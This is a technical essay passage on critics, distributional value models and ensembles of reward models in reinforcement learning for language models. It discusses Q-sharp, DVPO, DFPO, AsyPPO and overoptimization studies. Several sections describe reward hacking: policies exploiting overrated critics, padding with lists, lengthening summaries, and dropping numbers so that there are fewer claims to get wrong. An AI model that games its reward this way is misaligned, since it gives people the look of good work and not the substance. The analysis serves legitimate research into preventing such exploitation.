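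Acting on a low quantile can make the choice worse. The 0.1-quantile of a 0/1 return is 1 if the probability of failure is below 10%, and 0 otherwise. A familiar prefix that the critic correctly rates at 0.85 therefore gets a quantile of 0, while the overrated prefix gets 1. A quantile of a 0/1 return never falls as the predicted probability of success, p, rises, so ranking by quantiles can create ties but cannot move an overrated prefix below one with a lower prediction. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't help at the top of the ranking either, because the penalty shrinks as p rises above one half.

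Even a critic that reasoned perfectly about its own ignorance could not express it in this distribution. Suppose it is certain that one prefix has a true value of 0.5, and for another it considers true values of 0 and 1 equally likely. In both cases it should predict success with probability 0.5. More generally, if the critic's beliefs about p have mean m, then

expected outcome variance + variance of the beliefs = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p) = m(1 − m)

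The sum depends only on m, so we can't tell from the sum alone how much of it comes from ignorance. Estimating that share requires a different measurement, such as the disagreement between several critics.

### When the spread adds information

The objection is weaker when rewards are graded. Suppose a critic cannot distinguish sound essays, which score 0.9, from similar-looking flawed ones, which score 0.2. If 60% of these essays are sound, their mean score is 0.62. A distributional critic can distinguish this mixture from essays that always score 0.62, and a risk-averse search could then choose the essays with the predictable score. Some of the mixture's spread comes from the critic's limitations, since a better critic could separate the sound essays from the flawed ones.

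A per-token penalty in the reward can also affect the spread of returns. If two approaches to a problem succeed equally often but one occasionally runs to ten times the usual length, the penalty makes their returns differ in both mean and spread. A developer with a fixed budget may care about both.

A distributional loss might also teach a network better features from limited data, even where the ideal mean is the same. This could make the mean more accurate even if the rest of the distribution is never used. None of these exceptions covers text outside the training data, where the critic can predict a narrow distribution around a value that is far too high.

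### Guiding a language model with Q♯

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a learned return distribution to guide decoding without changing the language model's weights. At every prefix, their method samples the next token with probability proportional to

(ordinary probability of the token) × E[exp(Z / η)]

Here Z is the return if the unguided model finishes the response after that token, and η sets the penalty for drifting from the unguided model. If the distribution of Z is exact, this rule gives the best possible trade-off between reward and drift.

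The exponential favours a small chance of a high return. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.1, and another leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of continuations and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean, 0.1 against 0.05, but at η = 0.1 its factor is 2.7, while the second token's is about 1,100. Preferring the second token is correct because the method also guides later tokens and can steer towards the successful continuations. Beam search failed in the 20-bit example because its value function, though exact for the unguided model, did not account for this later guidance.

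The same emphasis makes errors in the upper tail harmful when rewards are graded. If a token always leads to a reward of 0.5 but the critic assigns a 1% chance to a reward of 1, the predicted mean rises by only 0.005, yet the token's factor becomes 2.5 times as large. In this case, a small error affects a distributional critic more than a critic that predicts only a mean.

In the mathematics experiments, the reward is 0 or 1 and the factor reduces to

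1 + p (exp(1/η) − 1)

which at η = 0.1 is about 1 + 22,025p. The critic needs to supply only p. Zhou and colleagues accordingly give it one output and train it with binary cross-entropy, which makes it the simplest kind of classification critic.

The Q♯ paper compares its method with controlled decoding (CD), which multiplies each token's probability by exp(p/η). The Q♯ factor is nearly proportional to p for all but tiny values of p, so mistaking a true value of 0.3 for 0.9 triples the token's weight. Under CD at the same η, the same mistake multiplies the weight by about 400. Q♯ is still vulnerable when the text has almost no chance of success, where mistaking a true value of 0.01 for 0.95 multiplies the weight by about 95. Q♯'s better protection comes from its decoding formula and would be the same for a critic trained with squared error.

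Q♯ also changes the critic's training data. The guided model writes a response up to a random point, the unguided model finishes it, and the critic trains on the outcome. The prefixes therefore come from the critic's own guidance, while the target remains success under the unguided model.

The theory assumes that each token fully determines the next prefix, which is true of text, and that the critic's network can represent the true return distribution. It also assumes a learning procedure whose total loss stays close to that of the true distribution as data accumulate. Under these assumptions, the average shortfall from the best trade-off between reward and drift approaches zero. For 0/1 rewards, the network only has to represent the correct mean. But the bound on the shortfall grows with the number of possible tokens, about 128,000 for the Llama 3 models in the experiments, and with 1/p,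 where p is the unguided model's probability of success at the prefixes where it is least likely to succeed. The guarantee is therefore weak for problems that the unguided model almost never solves.

In the experiments, a critic with 1 billion parameters guided models with 8 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent, and drift as the KL divergence from the unguided model.

| Benchmark and model | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | Drift, CD | Drift, Q♯ |
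|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ was slightly more accurate than CD and drifted much less. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance on GSM8K, CD drifted sharply and became less accurate than the unguided model, while Q♯ remained stable. CD's drop in accuracy looks like exploitation, but they did not compare the critic's predictions with true values. They describe CD as differing from Q♯ in its squared-error loss, its fixed dataset and its formula, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic's loss.

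A separate test changes only the loss. On validation problems, cross-entropy beat squared error by 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K and by 67.4% to 65.4% on MATH. With about 750 problems in each set, both differences are within one standard error if the runs were independent. Adding a second round of data from the guided model raised the scores by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, about as much as changing the loss did.

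Zhou and colleagues also used the critic to pick the best of eight complete responses. On GSM8K with Llama 3, the chosen response was correct 85.9% of the time when the unguided model generated the candidates and 86.0% when the guided model did, even though a single guided response was 9 points more accurate than a single unguided one. A simple vote among the guided responses reached 88.1%. These results could mean that guidance had already filled the candidates with text that the critic scores highly, whether or not it is correct, but less variety among guided responses could also explain them.

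### Quantile critics in PPO

*DisPPO*, presented at ICML 2026, uses quantile regression to train the critic in PPO. It covers mathematics, database queries, tool use and training on preferences, and claims improvements over strong existing methods with little extra training overhead. Its motivation is that the same partial answer can lead to very different outcomes. This argument is stronger for preference scores than for answers marked right or wrong, where the success probability already determines the distribution of outcomes.

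In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues let the distribution affect the policy directly. Their critic predicts both bins and quantiles, and they amplify the advantages for tails they consider informative. They report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on mathematical benchmarks. However, amplifying tails is not cautious. If the critic's upper tail is too high, the method could amplify that error too.

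*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a quantile critic in PPO. Its critic averages three output heads on a shared network, each predicting 200 quantiles. The method computes a separate GAE advantage at each quantile level and gives the policy the average of all 200. Because GAE is linear in rewards and values, this average equals the ordinary advantage computed from the critic's mean. The policy update never uses a low quantile on its own, so the distribution can help only by changing how the critic learns its mean.

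To the quantile Huber loss, Zhu and colleagues add several terms that shape the tails, which they define as the lowest and highest 10% of the quantiles. Two of them are

- lower tail: max(0, predicted variance − target variance)
- upper tail: max(0, target variance − predicted variance)

The lower-tail term pulls the lowest quantiles together when they spread further than their targets. The upper-tail term pushes the highest quantiles apart when they are too close together. These terms are meant to damp noisy low rewards while preserving signs of high ones.

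Each quantile's target mixes one observed outcome, rather than many from the same prefix, with the critic's own predictions of that quantile at later prefixes, weighted as in GAE. The outcome shifts all 200 targets equally, so it adds no spread. At λ = 1, with no discounting, all the targets equal the outcome, so their variance is zero and the upper-tail term never takes effect. At lower λ, the spread that the term is meant to match comes entirely from the critic's predictions.

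### Results under noisy rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with imperfect rewards. In mathematics and science, they used the majority answer among five of the model's own attempts as the answer key, so some keys were wrong. In dialogue, a learned reward model scored the conversations, and GPT-4o graded the trained policies with a fixed rubric. The worst-case variant of PPO uses the lowest of several value predictions as the critic's estimate.

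| Method | Dialogue | Mathematics, after training on science | Mathematics, after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.26% | 58.40% | 58.40% |
| PPO | 85.20% | 63.27% | 58.40% |
| Worst-case PPO | no usable result | 60.74% | 60.56% |
| DVPO | 86.79% | 66.48% | 66.45% |

In dialogue, DVPO finished only half a point above the starting model and scored below PPO in two of the five domains. The mathematics results are more favorable but uncertain. All the scores on the 2024 AIME are multiples of 1/60, which suggests two attempts at each of 30 problems. The 5-point gap between DVPO and PPO after science training would then be a difference of three correct attempts. If all the attempts were independent, DVPO's average lead of 3.2 points would be about 1.2 standard errors. The 8-point lead after mathematics training is stronger evidence.

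Modelling the distribution alone did not beat PPO. With only the quantile loss, the critic trained on science gave 61.37% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 63.27% for PPO. Adding a term that makes the three heads agree raised this to 63.73%, the largest single gain, and the remaining terms raised it to 66.48%. Changing the tail width from 10% to 5% lowered accuracy to 61.82%, and changing it to 20% lowered it to 62.77%, both below PPO. The agreement term also suppresses differences between the heads that might have indicated the critic's epistemic uncertainty.

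The worst-case variant is a poor test of pessimism because its two published descriptions differ. *DVPO* (Zhu and colleagues) describes it as the minimum over several heads, and *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) as the minimum over 200 predictions from a distribution, yet both report identical scores for it. If those 200 predictions were accurate quantiles of a 0/1 return, the lowest would be zero for every prefix with at least a 0.5% chance of failure, so the critic would hardly distinguish between prefixes. A minimum over independently trained heads would instead be low where the heads disagree.

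### Noise and errors that a policy seeks out

Random noise in rewards does not favor particular text. If 20% of verdicts are flipped at random, a prefix with a true value of p has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.6p, so values of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.38 and 0.62. The noise narrows the gap between them and slows learning, but it preserves their order, and more data reduce the remaining error.

An exploitable error depends on the text, so the policy can write more of whatever the critic overrates. A method can therefore tolerate flipped verdicts well and still produce bad text that its critic overrates.

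The wrong answer keys in Zhu and colleagues' experiments fall between these cases. They reward the same wrong answer every time, but the errors are in the reward, not in the critic. The experiments do not test for exploitation of the critic, because they report final accuracy and do not compare the critic's predictions with true values as the policy changes.

DVPO's loss is also not pessimistic. A pessimistic critic would lower its estimate for suspicious text, but several parts of DVPO's loss push the estimate up. If the upper-tail term raises the highest 10% of the quantiles by an average of 0.2, the mean rises by 0.02. Pulling the lowest quantiles up towards the others also raises the mean. Another term penalizes the critic only when its mean falls below the target's. Zhu and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.2. Adding it at that weight to a plain squared-error loss, (y − θ)²,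 would raise the ideal prediction for the half-finished solution from 0.3 to 0.33.

### A flow critic and longer training

DFPO replaces the list of quantiles with a flow, which turns random numbers into samples of the return. In training, a number moves in a straight line from a random starting value x₀ to a target return x₁. The network learns to predict the number's velocity, x₁ − x₀, from its current position, the time and the prefix. Following the learned velocities from many starting values would produce a whole distribution of returns.

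Zhu and colleagues recommend taking only one step from each starting value. At the start, the network receives the prefix and x₀, but x₀ carries no information about the return, so the best velocity is the mean return minus x₀. One step therefore takes every starting value to the mean, and the outputs no longer represent a distribution of returns. DFPO's additional loss terms may change this result, but Zhu and colleagues describe the single step as an approximation to an expectation.

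DFPO reached 67.29% in mathematics after training on science, slightly above DVPO, and 65.96% after training on mathematics, slightly below it. Adding the explicit penalty for tail risk lowered the science-trained result from 64.36% to 64.16%, while the terms that keep the flow's paths consistent raised it by almost 2 points. Scores for some comparison methods also differed between the two papers. Reinforce++, an algorithm without a critic, averaged 61.35% after mathematics training in the first paper and 63.81% in the second, so such results can vary by more than 2 points between runs or settings.

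The dialogue results are more striking. After 1,000 training steps, PPO's score had fallen to 61.55%, while DFPO's was 87.31%, about a point above the starting model's. A policy that deteriorates during long training against a learned reward model has probably exploited that model. DFPO avoided the decline, perhaps by learning better values or perhaps only by changing the policy less. Tracking the reward model's score, the GPT-4o grades and the drift from the starting model in both runs would help distinguish these explanations.

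## Ensembles of critics

An ensemble is a set of critics that score the same text, and a rule for combining their scores. Disagreement between the critics might show how unreliable their scores are on unfamiliar text, which a single critic's predicted distribution of returns cannot show. An optimizer also gains little from text that only one critic overrates, because the combined score stays low unless other critics overrate it too.

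The earlier best-of-n example had a critic that gave one response in 100 a score of 0.95 when its true value was 0.1. With 256 samples, best-of-n returned one of these responses 92% of the time. Suppose three critics each overrate one response in 100, independently, and the system uses the lowest of their scores. A bad response keeps its score of 0.95 only if all three critics overrate it, which happens once in a million responses. The chance that best-of-n returns such a response from 256 samples falls to 0.03%. If the three critics overrate the same responses, the chance stays at 92%.

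### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the critics' scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum. A compromise subtracts a multiple k of the scores' standard deviation from their mean, which penalizes text that the critics disagree about. The three rules can pick three different winners from the same scores, as here with k = 1:

| Response | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
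|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | **0.61** |
| C | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | **0.60** | 0.60 |

Under the compromise rule, response A wins if k is below 0.80, B wins if k is between 0.80 and 1.15, and C wins if k is above 1.15.

None of the rules can show whether A is good. Two critics may have overrated it, or the third may have underrated it. If the third critic is wrong, the cautious rules discard the best response. Caution helps only when disagreement indicates overrating more often than underrating. This is usually the case among responses that an optimizer has selected for high scores, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-n tends to be overrated.

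### The minimum rule in continuous control

The minimum rule became popular in continuous control, where a policy chooses numerical actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) studied algorithms that adjust the policy to raise a critic's score. They trained policies for two simulated walking robots and found that the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states was clearly too high compared with the returns of 1,000 attempts.

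An older remedy, Double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses each to evaluate the actions that the other one favours. This removes the bias if the critics' errors are independent. But the two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's predictions, and some overestimation remained. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore trained both critics towards

reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

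where Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' predictions for the next action and γ is the discount factor. This target can never exceed the one that a single critic would supply. The resulting algorithm, TD3, greatly reduced the overestimation.

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates biases the result downward. If two critics have unbiased Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the minimum is too low by σ√((1 − ρ)/π) on average, which is 0.56σ for independent errors and 0.18σ at ρ = 0.9. The shortfall grows with the number of critics, reaching 1.16σ for five critics with independent errors.

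Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low scores and so does not spread their errors. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) claims that underestimates do not accumulate during training. That seems too strong, because the feedback that inflates values in Q-learning can also deflate them. If the minimum lowers every target by u, then at γ = 0.99 all the values end up 100u too low. A uniform shift would do no harm, since it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But critics disagree most about actions the policy has rarely tried, so the minimum lowers their values most, and the policy may never collect the experience that would correct them. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a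 milder target that mixes the minimum with the average of the two critics.

The same drawback would arise with text. A conservative ensemble would mark down correct solutions that use unusual methods along with unusual mistakes, because both are unfamiliar.

### Why shared errors survive

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the critics' errors are correlated. Suppose m critics have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by m², which gives

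σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With five critics, the variance falls only to 0.92σ² at ρ = 0.9, but to 0.36σ² at ρ = 0.2. Adding more critics cannot bring it below ρσ². In the Gaussian model of best-of-n, with n = 100 and both standard deviations equal to 1 for a single critic, the consequences are:

| Scorer | Variance of the error | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
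| Mean of five, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.46 |

In this model, each critic's error is the sum of a part shared by all the critics, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the critics' own parts. At ρ = 0.2, the shared part makes up 20% of the error variance for one critic but 56% for the mean of five, so most of the error that selection selects for in the mean is shared by all five critics.

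No other combination rule can remove the shared part of the error either, because it uses only the critics' scores. A response with a true value of 0.1 that every critic scores at 0.95 has the same scores as a response that every critic correctly scores at 0.95. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores can even favour the bad response, because the critics agree about it.

An ensemble's usefulness depends on how correlated its critics' errors are on the text that the optimizer finds, where the correlation can be higher than on ordinary text. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* had learned that short responses were more often correct, and the policy exploited this by shortening its responses. Any critic trained on that policy's outcomes could learn the same association, so an ensemble of five would probably have favored short responses too.

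### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tested ensembles of reward models before ensembles of critics. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large gold reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data. The proxies differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

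One study compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the variance. The variance penalty makes the result depend on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Gold scores did not decline as n grew under the minimum or the variance penalty, but they did under the mean when labels were noisy.

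Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 for drift from the starting policy stopped over-optimization without notably lowering performance. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which did lower performance. Four proxies worked about as well as five and noticeably better than three.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO. When the policy maximized the mean score, the variance between the proxies' scores nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, so the policy had moved towards text on which the proxies' errors differed. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from text on which the proxies' scores differed, but low disagreement could also occur on text that all five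 proxies overrate.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much of the error ensemble members share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five that all came from the same pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, and ensembles of five that each came from a different one.

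Reward models trained on comparisons need an adjustment before an ensemble can use their minimum score. Each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, so a model with a large negative constant would always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards zero. Critics trained on observed outcomes don't have this problem because they all predict the same quantity.

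The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often gave different winners in best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, two of the largest models scored the same summary highest out of 64 only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 43% of the time if they shared it.

The scores of those winners directly measure shared error. The reward model that picked them gave them an average of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining as that model gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, although all three averages were equal for unselected summaries. The models with the same pretraining therefore missed more than half of the overrating that the separately pretrained models detected. The separately pretrained models probably missed some too, because they were trained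 on the same comparisons.

The diverse ensembles also chose better summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single scorer, 87.3% with the mean of five scorers that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five that did not. For the diverse ensemble, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum score gave 88.3%. These more cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for smaller reward models on this task.

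Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for dialogue policies trained on the mean of the smallest reward models' scores. A smaller drift penalty lets the policy optimize harder.

| Drift penalty | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
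| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The diverse ensemble allowed more optimization before quality eventually fell. With the largest reward models, however, quality was still rising at the smallest penalty tested.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had picked up in training. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Training against individual members of the ensemble generally produced the same patterns, and the ensemble did not prevent them. They attribute this to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, which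 are good near the training data but too low far from it, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Eisenstein and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues, perhaps because the studies were designed differently. Coste and colleagues took their labels and final grades from the same gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, and found more reward hacking when the grader was a language model that had not been trained on them. A grader trained on the same data as the ensemble can also share the ensemble's errors.

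Running five full models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers give one network several output layers instead. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three output layers performed about as well under PPO as three separate models. Given the measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues, this result may owe more to the limits of separate models with shared pretraining than to the diversity of the output layers. Zhu and colleagues also average several output layers on one network in DVPO's critic.

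### Two small critics in PPO

Shared pretraining was also a problem for ensembles of critics. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) introduces AsyPPO, which replaces PPO's large critic with smaller ones. It trains policies of 4 to 14 billion parameters with critics as small as 0.6 billion. The researchers first added a second small critic and averaged the two predictions, but this helped little. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same responses, so they behaved almost identically and ρ in the formula was close to 1.

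The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, and each of the two critics trains on a different half of them with squared error. Splitting the responses within each prompt ensures that both critics train on every problem. With this split, the critics' predictions differed clearly, and their average guided the policy better.

It is not obvious why splitting the responses between critics should make their average more accurate. If each critic only recorded the success rate on each prompt, the average of the rates from two sets of 16 responses would equal the rate from all 32, so splitting would give the critics different estimates without improving their average. Neural networks do not simply compute averages, and two networks trained on different halves may generalize better together than one trained on everything. But splitting the responses does not remove errors that come from shared pretraining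 or from patterns present in both halves.

AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between its critics in two ways:

- It ignores the advantages at the 20% of prefixes where the critics agree most, on the grounds that the policy has little left to learn there.
- It leaves the 20% of prefixes where they disagree most out of the entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards varied token choices.

Neither use penalizes text that the critics overrate. Where the critics disagree about a prefix, AsyPPO keeps the full advantages and only stops encouraging exploration, whereas a cautious method would lower the prefix's value.

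Liu and colleagues report that, after training on 5,000 problems, AsyPPO improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy was about 3 points more accurate than with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could not guide that policy, but two could. Peak memory use was about 20% lower than with a full-sized critic.

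It is uncertain how much of this comes from having two critics. Ignoring the advantages at prefixes where the critics agreed added about 6 points in a test that reused each response four times, and restricting the entropy bonus added about 7 points over leaving it unrestricted. The comparisons for the largest policy include both changes. Liu and colleagues leave tests with more random seeds to future work.

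They found that the mean of the two critics worked better than the minimum, and took this as a sign that overestimation is not a major problem in training language models. The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Their published settings for the policy used in this comparison have λ = 1, so the critics serve only as a baseline, and an overestimate cannot favour one token over another on average. Taking the minimum therefore doesn't protect against overestimation, and it makes the baseline too low, which adds noise. At a lower λ, the minimum would also apply to the predictions for later prefixes and would lower the estimated advantage of tokens that lead to text on which the critics disagree, so a comparison at λ = 0.95 would be informative. The success of the minimum in robotics isn't evidence about this case either, because a critic trained at λ = 1 does not learn from its own predictions.

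### An ensemble inside beam search

Search depends on the critic's ranking, so it tests an ensemble more directly than using the critic as a baseline does. In their study of scaling flaws, Yu, Li and Wang found that beam search with a value model fell behind repeated sampling as the number of solutions grew. Their *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025) returns to this problem and gives the value model an output layer with ten components. Each component adds a fixed random function of the network's internal features and a learned correction to the mean prediction. Training with squared error makes the correction cancel the random function on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text the random functions remain, so the components disagree.

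This detects unfamiliarity only in the shared network's features. A flawed solution in a familiar style may produce nearly the same features as a sound one, and then all ten components will give it similar scores.

The search draws a random combination of the components, scores every candidate with that combination rather than with the components' average or minimum, and keeps the best one. It repeats this with new draws until it has kept enough different candidates. A candidate with an uncertain score is therefore kept in some draws and not in others. The table shows coverage on GSM8K in percent.

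| Final solutions | Repeated sampling | Search with the mean prediction | Search with random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Both searches use the same trained network, so the difference comes from the selection method. With 16 solutions, search had done worse than repeated sampling, and random combinations closed almost all of that gap. With a single solution, they lowered performance by 7.6 points, because one random draw is less reliable than the mean.

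Part of the gain may come from variety rather than from knowing where the value model is unreliable. Yu and colleagues' earlier study found that nearly random selection also kept a valid prefix more often than selecting the top-scoring candidates did. Comparing against a search that adds the same amount of noise to every candidate, whatever its uncertainty, would separate the two explanations.

Yu and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by the mean plus the standard deviation, which favours candidates the critics disagree on. This did worse than ignoring the disagreement, as one would expect if disputed candidates with high scores tend to be overrated. They did not try subtracting the standard deviation. They also report that uncertainty estimates helped little on the harder MATH problems, where the value model was poor, and recommend improving the value model first in such cases.

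### When every member learned the wrong target

Some errors are shared because of the labels. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, consider process reward models trained on continuations from one policy, π₁, and used to guide another, π₂. They split the error at a prefix into

prediction − value under π₂ = (prediction − value under π₁) + (value under π₁ − value under π₂)

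The first bracket is the model's own error. The second comes from the difference between the two policies, and it is positive when a strong policy wrote the continuations and a weaker one uses the scores. To observe it, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model for problems with images and had a 2-billion-parameter model finish each prefix 16 times. The reward model's predictions were too high on average, even on familiar kinds of problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

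Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, weights each member of an ensemble by its reliability for the given prefix, as estimated by a separate network trained on held-out continuations. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−score/β), which shifts weight towards the members with lower scores. A large β leaves the reliability weights almost unchanged, and a very small β brings the combined score close to the minimum. For response A in the table of combination rules, equal reliability and β = 0.25 give a combined score of 0.61, between the mean of 0.80 and the minimum of 0.50. They report more accurate scores and better results from test-time scaling on several image-reasoning benchmarks.

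Reweighting can offset a difference between policies only to the extent that the ensemble members disagree. Suppose the strong policy completes a prefix correctly 80% of the time and the weak one 30%. Members that have learned the strong policy's labels well will all predict about 0.8, and no weighting of those scores can produce 0.3. Labelling the prefixes with the weak policy's continuations would correct the target directly, even for a single critic.
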